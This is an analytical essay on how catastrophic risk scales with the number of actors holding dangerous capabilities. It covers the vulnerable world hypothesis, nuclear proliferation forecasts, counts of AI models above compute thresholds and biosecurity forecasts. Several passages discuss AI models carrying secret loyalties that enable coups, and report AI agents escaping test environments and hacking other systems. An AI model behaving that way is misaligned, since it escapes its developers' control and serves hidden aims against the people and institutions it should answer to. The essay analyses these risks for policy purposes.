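The formula needs adjusting when some actors are more dangerous than others. Suppose one actor has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and 499 others each have a one in 100,000 chance. The total is 20.4 per cent, and removing all 499 would only lower it to 20 per cent. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) wants researchers to combine the study of people who would like to destroy the world with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", the actors who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. Those actors could be a few powerful institutions rather than thousands of angry individuals.

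Actors also respond to the same events. Suppose that one decade in ten is so violent that each of 500 actors has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, and that nobody attacks in the other nine. Each actor's average chance is still 1 per cent per decade, but the chance of at least one attack in any given decade is about 10 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent if the actors decided independently. The expected number of attacks is the same in both cases, because there would be about 50 in a violent decade. Shared motives therefore leave more decades without an attack but concentrate the attacks in the others, when hospitals and governments would be least able to cope.

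### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if p stayed tiny but nearly everyone became capable. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its policing and global governance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or the loss of over half of global economic output for more than a decade.

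Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". He imagines a world in which physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". Hundreds of them might each destroy a city, though none could bomb hundreds of cities alone.

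A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help much, and estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether the technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to many thousands. Halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. In the simple formula, by contrast, halving N nearly halves the risk when the risk is small. That formula applies to a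 world where catastrophe is still unlikely, while Bostrom's estimate applies to one that has already drawn a black ball.

Having few holders would not make the world safe if those holders had strong reasons to attack. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets whichever state strikes first survive almost unharmed. Two ordinary governments with such a weapon could be more dangerous than many governments with a weapon that none of them has reason to use.

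His general remedy combines policing that can stop almost any individual with global governance that can restrain states. In one scenario, everyone wears cameras and microphones, and computers monitor them for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers, and he treats the hypothesis as an open question.

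Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn is a crude model because new technologies build on existing ones. Researchers could therefore map which technologies lead to which and find the dangerous ones before anybody reaches them. He also argues that totalitarian rule turns some people into would-be destroyers, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His evidence comes largely from a novel, Cixin Liu's *The Three-Body Problem*, which makes the argument plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that faster and broader progress can lower the chance of drawing a black ball, and that a global surveillance state may raise it.

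The hypothesis is also hard to test. Because it has no deadline, no number of safe decades could refute it, and clear evidence for it might not appear until a catastrophe happens.

### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

Adding holders can increase the danger even if none of them wants to do harm. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some action alone, and will do so only if it seems good for everyone. Whoever judges the action most favourably decides for the whole group. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrongly thinks it is beneficial.

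The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake. Suppose an action has a true value of −1 and each member's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four members and 97 per cent with twenty.

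The hydrogen bomb is one of their examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Similarly, it takes only one developer who thinks a dangerous AI model is safe to release it openly.

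Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by following a majority vote or demanding stronger evidence. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least 1, rather than whenever their estimate is above zero.

The history of lone dissenters is the main evidence against this principle. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that punishment, loyalty and the desire to conform already hold people back too much. But the post acknowledges that some areas, such as weapons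 technology, call for particular caution. The objection is strong for science and politics in general, where others can usually correct a mistake, but much weaker for publishing a dangerous design, which nobody can take back.

### Could more nuclear states mean fewer wars?

Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more stable. A state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival risks losing its own cities, so as more states get the bomb, there are fewer that others would dare to attack. He thought a handful of weapons would deter an enemy, even if the enemy only suspected they existed. His main evidence was the long peace among the great powers after 1945.

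In terms of the formula, Waltz was claiming that p, each state's chance of starting a nuclear war, falls as N, the number of nuclear-armed states, rises. If N doubled from nine to 18, p would have to halve to keep the total risk the same. The number of pairs of states that could fight would rise even faster, from 36 to 153, though most pairs are not enemies.

Kroenig criticises Waltz in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (U.S. Army War College Press, 2014). He argues that leaders cannot credibly threaten to start a suicidal war, but they can let a crisis become more dangerous until one side gives way. He counts 20 nuclear crises since 1945 in which states ran a real risk of war. He also finds a contradiction in Waltz's position. If nuclear war could never happen, nobody would fear it, but if it could, more nuclear states might make it more likely. Waltz could fairly answer that a small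 chance of nuclear war might be enough to prevent many ordinary wars. The disagreement is then about whether the wars prevented would have killed more people than the occasional nuclear war would.

Scott Sagan replied to Waltz that organisations control nuclear weapons and make mistakes that no rational leader would choose. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it is ready, or fail to protect their own weapons from a surprise attack. Safety systems can also fail in unforeseen ways. Even the United States, with decades of experience, mistakenly sent fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan in 2006. Most such errors happen in peacetime, when they are unlikely to start a war. But in a crisis, one side could mistake an accident for an attack.

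The record since 1945 is not enough to settle whether the world is safer when few actors hold catastrophic capability. By the dates used here, the nuclear-armed states have held their weapons for a combined total of about 530 years, and none has used one in war since Nagasaki. Even if each of those years were an independent test, that record would be compatible with a risk of use of up to about 0.6 per cent per state per year, or about 5 per cent a year for nine states together.

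Waltz's argument applies only to actors who have something to lose and expect their victims to identify them. In another chapter of the Army War College volume, the French strategist François Heisbourg explains that a state needs reliable weapons to protect itself from retaliation, but terrorists don't seek that protection, so a crude device could be enough for them. Bostrom argues that even certain capture would not deter the apocalyptic residual. Biological and cyber attackers may also hope to stay anonymous, as the sender of the anthrax letters did for years. Deterrence is therefore a reason to worry less about a tenth nuclear state than about a new group like Aum Shinrikyo.

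### The danger of too few holders

If only a few actors hold a catastrophic capability, they might use it to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this possibility. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work without refusing.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could raise the risk of a coup. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. A head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company could attempt such a coup. The paper recommends rules against AI helping with coups, audits to find hidden loyalties, and shared access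 to capabilities so that no one group has a decisive advantage.

A simple model shows how this changes the calculation. Let s be the chance that a sole holder seizes power, and suppose that the chance falls in proportion as the number of holders rises. When both risks are small, the total is roughly:

Total risk = p × N + s ÷ N

If p is 0.1 per cent and s is 10 per cent, the total risk is about 10 per cent with one holder, 2 per cent with ten and 10 per cent with a hundred. The safest number of holders is the square root of s ÷ p, which is ten here. If p were one in a million, the safest number would be over 300. Nobody knows the true values, and the risk of a coup may not fall in inverse proportion to the number of holders. But in this model, a single holder is safest only if its chance of seizing power is no more than twice the chance that a typical holder would cause a catastrophe.

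Unlike making a virus, seizing power requires a lead over everyone else. Governments could therefore limit a few dangerous biological abilities while letting many organisations use the best general models.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work on frontier AI. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently worsen a model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system.

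Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find and correct mistakes, and he wants a publicly and privately funded "research commons" where independent scientists can work with frontier models. Such a commons would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous flaw or a secret loyalty. The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers can learn from a plane crash that the rest of the world survives, but they might not get a second chance after a catastrophic release. A commons could keep most of the benefit he describes by giving thousands of researchers supervised access to a model without publishing its weights.

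### Adaptation, attack and defence

Governments can also reduce the harm that each holder could do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. The paper argues that limiting access becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and cites a count of 29 organisations that had trained models using more compute than GPT-3.

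"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In the case of a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, perhaps with AI that detects intruders. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair, and it works even if nobody can identify or deter the attacker.

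Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. She calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But adaptation is slow and expensive, and its supporters have yet to show that it could keep up with open-weight models that arrive within months.

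Whether defenders gain from wide access depends on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides get better tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in some contests extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose an attacker and a defender each have the same chance, x, of finding a particular software flaw, and the defender fixes any flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, and the chance of that is x × (1 − x). This chance rises from 9 per cent when x is 10 per cent to 25 per cent when x is 50 per cent, then falls back to 9 per cent when x is 90 per cent. Better tools therefore make software more dangerous until each side finds about half the flaws, and safer after that.

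This fits the British forecast that AI will help attackers more than defenders at first. Whether defenders do better later depends on their having tools as good as the attackers' and installing fixes quickly. Biology is less favourable to defenders, because a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and give to billions of people, while a pandemic virus spreads by itself. The case for wide access is therefore much stronger for tools that find software flaws than for models that help design viruses.

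### Do AI agents count as actors?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes people who use AI as a weapon from people who lose control of it. In the second case, the AI itself might be an additional actor. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

An agent that breaks into a system while carrying out a task is only partly an independent actor, because a person set the task but nobody ordered the break-in. As long as the developer can switch the agent off, it makes more sense to treat the break-in as the developer's accident, which raises that developer's p but not N. An agent would be a new actor if it kept running on computers outside its developer's control and pursued aims that nobody had given it.

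Even then, counting each copy of the agent as a separate actor would be misleading, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. A million copies would resemble one actor with enormous resources more than a million independent actors.

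## How many actors are forecast to hold catastrophic capability?

The danger from a widely available capability depends on how many actors eventually have it, but few forecasters have tried to estimate that number. Nuclear forecasts count states, while most AI forecasts count large models. Biology forecasts mostly give the chance of an epidemic, which depends on what people do as well as on how many could cause one.

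### Expert surveys on nuclear weapons

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks several hundred foreign-policy experts each year what they expect over the next decade. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 447 people in 72 countries, surveyed in November and December 2025. Of these, 85 per cent expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons by 2036. The second column below covers only that 85 per cent, and the third converts its figures to shares of everyone surveyed.

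| Expected new nuclear state | Share of those expecting any | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 66% | 56% |
| Saudi Arabia | 53% | 45% |
| South Korea | 47% | 40% |
| Japan | 37% | 31% |
| Turkey | About 30% | About 26% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% |
| Poland | 15% | 13% |
| Taiwan | 11% | 9% |

The average respondent therefore named about 2.4 of these eight. That would be nearly as many as the three states that acquired the bomb in each of the fastest decades of the nuclear age, the 1960s and the ten years to 1988.

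Three years earlier, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033* similarly found that only 13 per cent of respondents expected no new nuclear state. Those who did expect new nuclear states predicted 1.6 on average, compared with about 2.8 in the later survey. The share of all respondents who named Iran fell from 68 to 56 per cent between the two surveys, so the increase came from other countries, several of them American allies. Matthew Kroenig, who directs the centre that runs the survey, argued separately at the time of the earlier one that Iran was highly likely to get the bomb as early as 2023, but it still has no known nuclear weapon.

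These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent thought a new nuclear state was 60 per cent likely, all of them might answer yes, and the share would be 100 per cent. The answers can also change quickly. The share expecting no use of nuclear weapons in the next ten years rose from 52 to 78 per cent in one year, which is hard to explain by any change in the world.

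In October 2024, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) gave Iran a 25 per cent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, which could have raised or lowered that chance.

### New nuclear states as random arrivals

A statistical forecast ignores opinion and extends the historical rate. Graves and Samuelson (2020), in *Forecasting nuclear proliferation/Simulating nuclear proliferation*, published one on Wikiversity, a site for open teaching and research material. They treat each country's first nuclear test as a random arrival, much as an engineer might treat calls to a telephone exchange. If new states arrive at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of exactly k arrivals in one year is:

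P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

After the first American nuclear test, eight more countries tested a weapon over the next 74 years. That is an average rate (λ) of about 0.11 per year, or one new country about every nine years. If that rate stayed constant, about eight more countries would be expected to test a weapon in the next 74 years, and the chance that none would do so in t years would be e^(−λt).

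The gaps between first tests have grown, so Graves and Samuelson also let the rate change over time. In the simplest version, the logarithm of λ follows a straight line. The estimated line slopes downwards, but with only eight arrivals the slope is not statistically significant, so they averaged the constant and sloping versions, giving more weight to the one the data supported better. The median forecast was 7.2 new nuclear states by the mid-2090s. When they added versions in which the trend could curve, the median fell to 5.4, with an 80 per cent range from 0 to 15.

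Graves and Samuelson conclude that proliferation will probably continue until something makes it effectively impossible. Their range supports this less strongly than it seems to, since its low end is zero new states. No new states have emerged in the six years since they wrote, but even at the constant rate, the chance of that was about 50%.

The result also depends on whether countries are dated from their first test or their first usable weapon. Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation*, the main article on the model, dates Israel from a suspected test in 1979, and the dataset leaves out South Africa because it has no known test of its own. The dataset dates Pakistan from its 1998 test, although Pakistan probably had a usable weapon by 1987. Counting usable weapons instead of tests would leave one arrival after 1988 rather than two, making the recent slowdown look sharper.

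The model leaves out why states want the bomb. Alliances, treaties and rivalries affect its forecast only through their influence on when countries got the bomb in the past. It also assumes that one country's test does not change its neighbours' chances of getting the bomb, so it cannot represent a test that leads neighbours to follow, as many experts fear could happen in the Middle East or East Asia. It counts countries that gain the bomb but not those that give it up, so its total can never fall.

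*Is there a "theory" for nuclear proliferation?*, a 2013 physics conference abstract, reaches a similar answer with a rival formula. It assumes that resistance to new nuclear states grows with their number, n, so that n rises at a rate proportional to 1/n and therefore grows with the square root of the time since 1945. Fitted to the dates of first tests, the formula predicts a tenth nuclear state in about 2023 and about 14 states by 2094. The tenth is already late, but not by enough to refute such a rough formula.

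### How forecasting platforms compare with the record

On Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can post probabilities, forecasters expect nuclear weapons to spread much faster than the record suggests. In June 2026 the 74 people who had answered *10 or More Nuclear-Armed States by 2035?* put the chance at 80 per cent. The forecast for NMorrison's (2023) shorter-term question, *Will a new nuclear-armed state emerge before 2030?*, was 55 per cent in both November 2025 and June 2026. The next table compares these figures with those from the random-arrivals formula, calculated from mid-2026 using the dates when states first had usable weapons.

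| Event | Metaculus | At the average rate since 1945 | At the rate since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new nuclear state before 2030 | 55% | 32% | 9% |
| Ten or more nuclear states before 2035 | 80% | 61% | 20% |

The forecast of 55 per cent by 2030 looks high, though the forecasters may have good reasons to depart from the record, such as the attacks on Iran and the allies' doubts about American protection. If Iran's chance is 25 per cent, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought, the forecast requires a 40 per cent chance that some other country will produce a bomb within three and a half years, and none of the others is known to have an active weapons programme. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance that any nuclear state would disarm before 2035, so nearly all the change they expect in the number of nuclear states is an increase.

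Specialist knowledge seems to help with this subject. *Long range subjective probability (2016)* scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. That is a reason to give the 2024 expert estimate more weight than a forecast from a platform open to everyone, at least on Iran.

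### AI models above a compute threshold

AI forecasters usually count models because governments have begun to regulate them by the amount of compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ in an export rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025.

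Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass these levels. They projected that the total computing power for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent for release in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

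| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10²⁷ operations | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their ranges. This is weak evidence, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

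The forecast has done better at the lowest threshold than at the higher ones. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, which was within the forecast range for the end of that year. Only two of them were above 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, brought that count to three, the bottom of the forecast range for that threshold. When Epoch AI described its data in 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so no known model had passed 10²⁷. The median forecast was two by the end of 2026. The true numbers could be higher, because developers now disclose little about their largest models.

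Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explained in late 2025 why training runs were growing more slowly. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of that year. Developers had also found that they could improve a model with less compute by teaching it to reason after its initial training. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in initial training than its predecessor. Josh You of Epoch AI did not expect an initial training run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027.

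A second projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gave about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its cautious scenario gave about 10 and its most aggressive one about 80. Both projections extend trends in Epoch AI's database of notable models, so the similar medians are not independent confirmation.

Neither projection counts developers. The 33 models came from 12 organisations, including ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Other Epoch AI data also lists Alibaba at this level, which would make 13. If the number of developers grew at the same rate as the number of models, about 60 developers would have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The true figure will probably be much lower, because a company that trains one large model usually trains more.

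### Why thresholds become a poorer guide

The number of models above 10²⁵ operations is not a good measure of danger, because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could have matched it three years later with less than 8 × 10²³ operations, far below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

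Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but they would then have far more models to check. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ operations by May 2025. *The Closing Window* warns that efficiency could eventually make the approach unworkable, for example if a single home graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to reach frontier capability below a threshold. A developer can train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model do more computation when it answers. *Beyond Training* still considers thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine first. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold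 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, including every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. With this threshold, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but the threshold reflects how close a model is to the lead rather than how dangerous it is. A model that could help someone make a virus would drop out of the count once another model was more than ten times larger.

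### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed forecast about AI and biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities or that governments and companies had taken certain precautions.

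| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the annual risk stayed at the baseline for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent. With an annual risk of 1.5 per cent, the ten-year chance would be about 14 per cent.

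Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, and later models have scored higher. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 is now 1.5 per cent. They might answer differently today, because they gave that figure when most of them thought AI was years away from matching the virologists, and before the largest laboratory trial had found little benefit for beginners. Some may also have assumed that a model that passed a written test would be a good laboratory teacher.

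The estimate of 0.4 per cent doesn't apply to December 2026 either. The safeguards in that scenario included a requirement to keep frontier models closed, but anyone can now download strong open-weight models.

We can't tell from this kind of estimate how many people are capable of causing an epidemic. An annual risk of 1.5 per cent could come from 15,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, or from 150 people who each have a one-in-10,000 chance. The two cases would need quite different precautions, since a government could hope to watch 150 people but not 15,000.

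*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises an earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, that covered the number of actors. Both the experts and the generalists expected that several countries would be thought to have biological weapons programmes by 2050, little change from the two to four suspected today. But the median expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 per cent, a hundred times the generalists' median.

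### What the forecasts imply for each type of actor

No published forecast covers every type of actor. The figures for different types cannot be added together, because an AI developer, unlike a nuclear state, has only a tool and not a weapon.

| Type of actor | Present evidence | Expected direction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Nine have nuclear weapons | Up by one to three by the mid-2030s | American allies lose faith in its protection, or Iran builds a bomb |
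| AI developers | At least 13 have trained a model above 10²⁵ operations | Up at any fixed level of capability | Efficiency keeps improving and investment continues |
| Organised groups | None has killed 1,000 people with a nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapon | Probably up for biological weapons and cyberattacks, little change for nuclear weapons | AI supplies skills that groups such as Aum Shinrikyo lacked |
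| Individuals | Righetti estimates that 89,000 could make a known virus | Up | Better advice from AI leads to success in the laboratory |

The entry for states depends heavily on expert estimates, which have usually been too high. If states keep acquiring nuclear weapons at the rate they have since 1988, the most likely number of new nuclear states by the mid-2030s is zero.

Forecasts about organised groups have the least evidence. In the Atlantic Council's latest survey, 8 per cent of respondents expected a terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, down from 19 per cent. This fits the view that AI cannot supply bomb material, but the survey had no questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

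Righetti comes closest to a forecast that connects the number of capable individuals with the resulting risk. He considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus like influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. He counts about 20 million such graduates with enough money to try, so this would add about two million capable people. He calculates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by someone acting alone would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply that the average epidemic in his model would kill about 1.4 million people.

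In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than beginners without it. A trial of that size could easily have missed a rise of a few percentage points, but probably not the ten-point rise assumed in Righetti's scenario. The result is some evidence against that scenario for the models in the trial, which are now more than a year old.
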